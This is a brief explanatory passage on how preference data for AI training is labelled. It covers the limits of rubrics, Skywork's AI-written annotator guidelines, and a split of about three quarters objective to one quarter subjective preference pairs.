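Rubrics make a developer's standards easier to inspect, but someone still has to decide which criteria to include and how much weight to give each. Two people can agree that a poem rhymes and has 14 lines but disagree about whether it is good. Skywork's AI-written guidelines can make annotators more consistent by telling them which preferences to apply, but they have the same limitation.

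Skywork classified about three quarters of its pairs as objective, most of them about facts, code, mathematics or specialist knowledge. These are the easiest for programs and AI judges with search tools to check. The remaining quarter includes more of the questions where developers need to know what people prefer. In 2025, Wang, Zeng and colleagues observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, despite having some of the strongest AI models.
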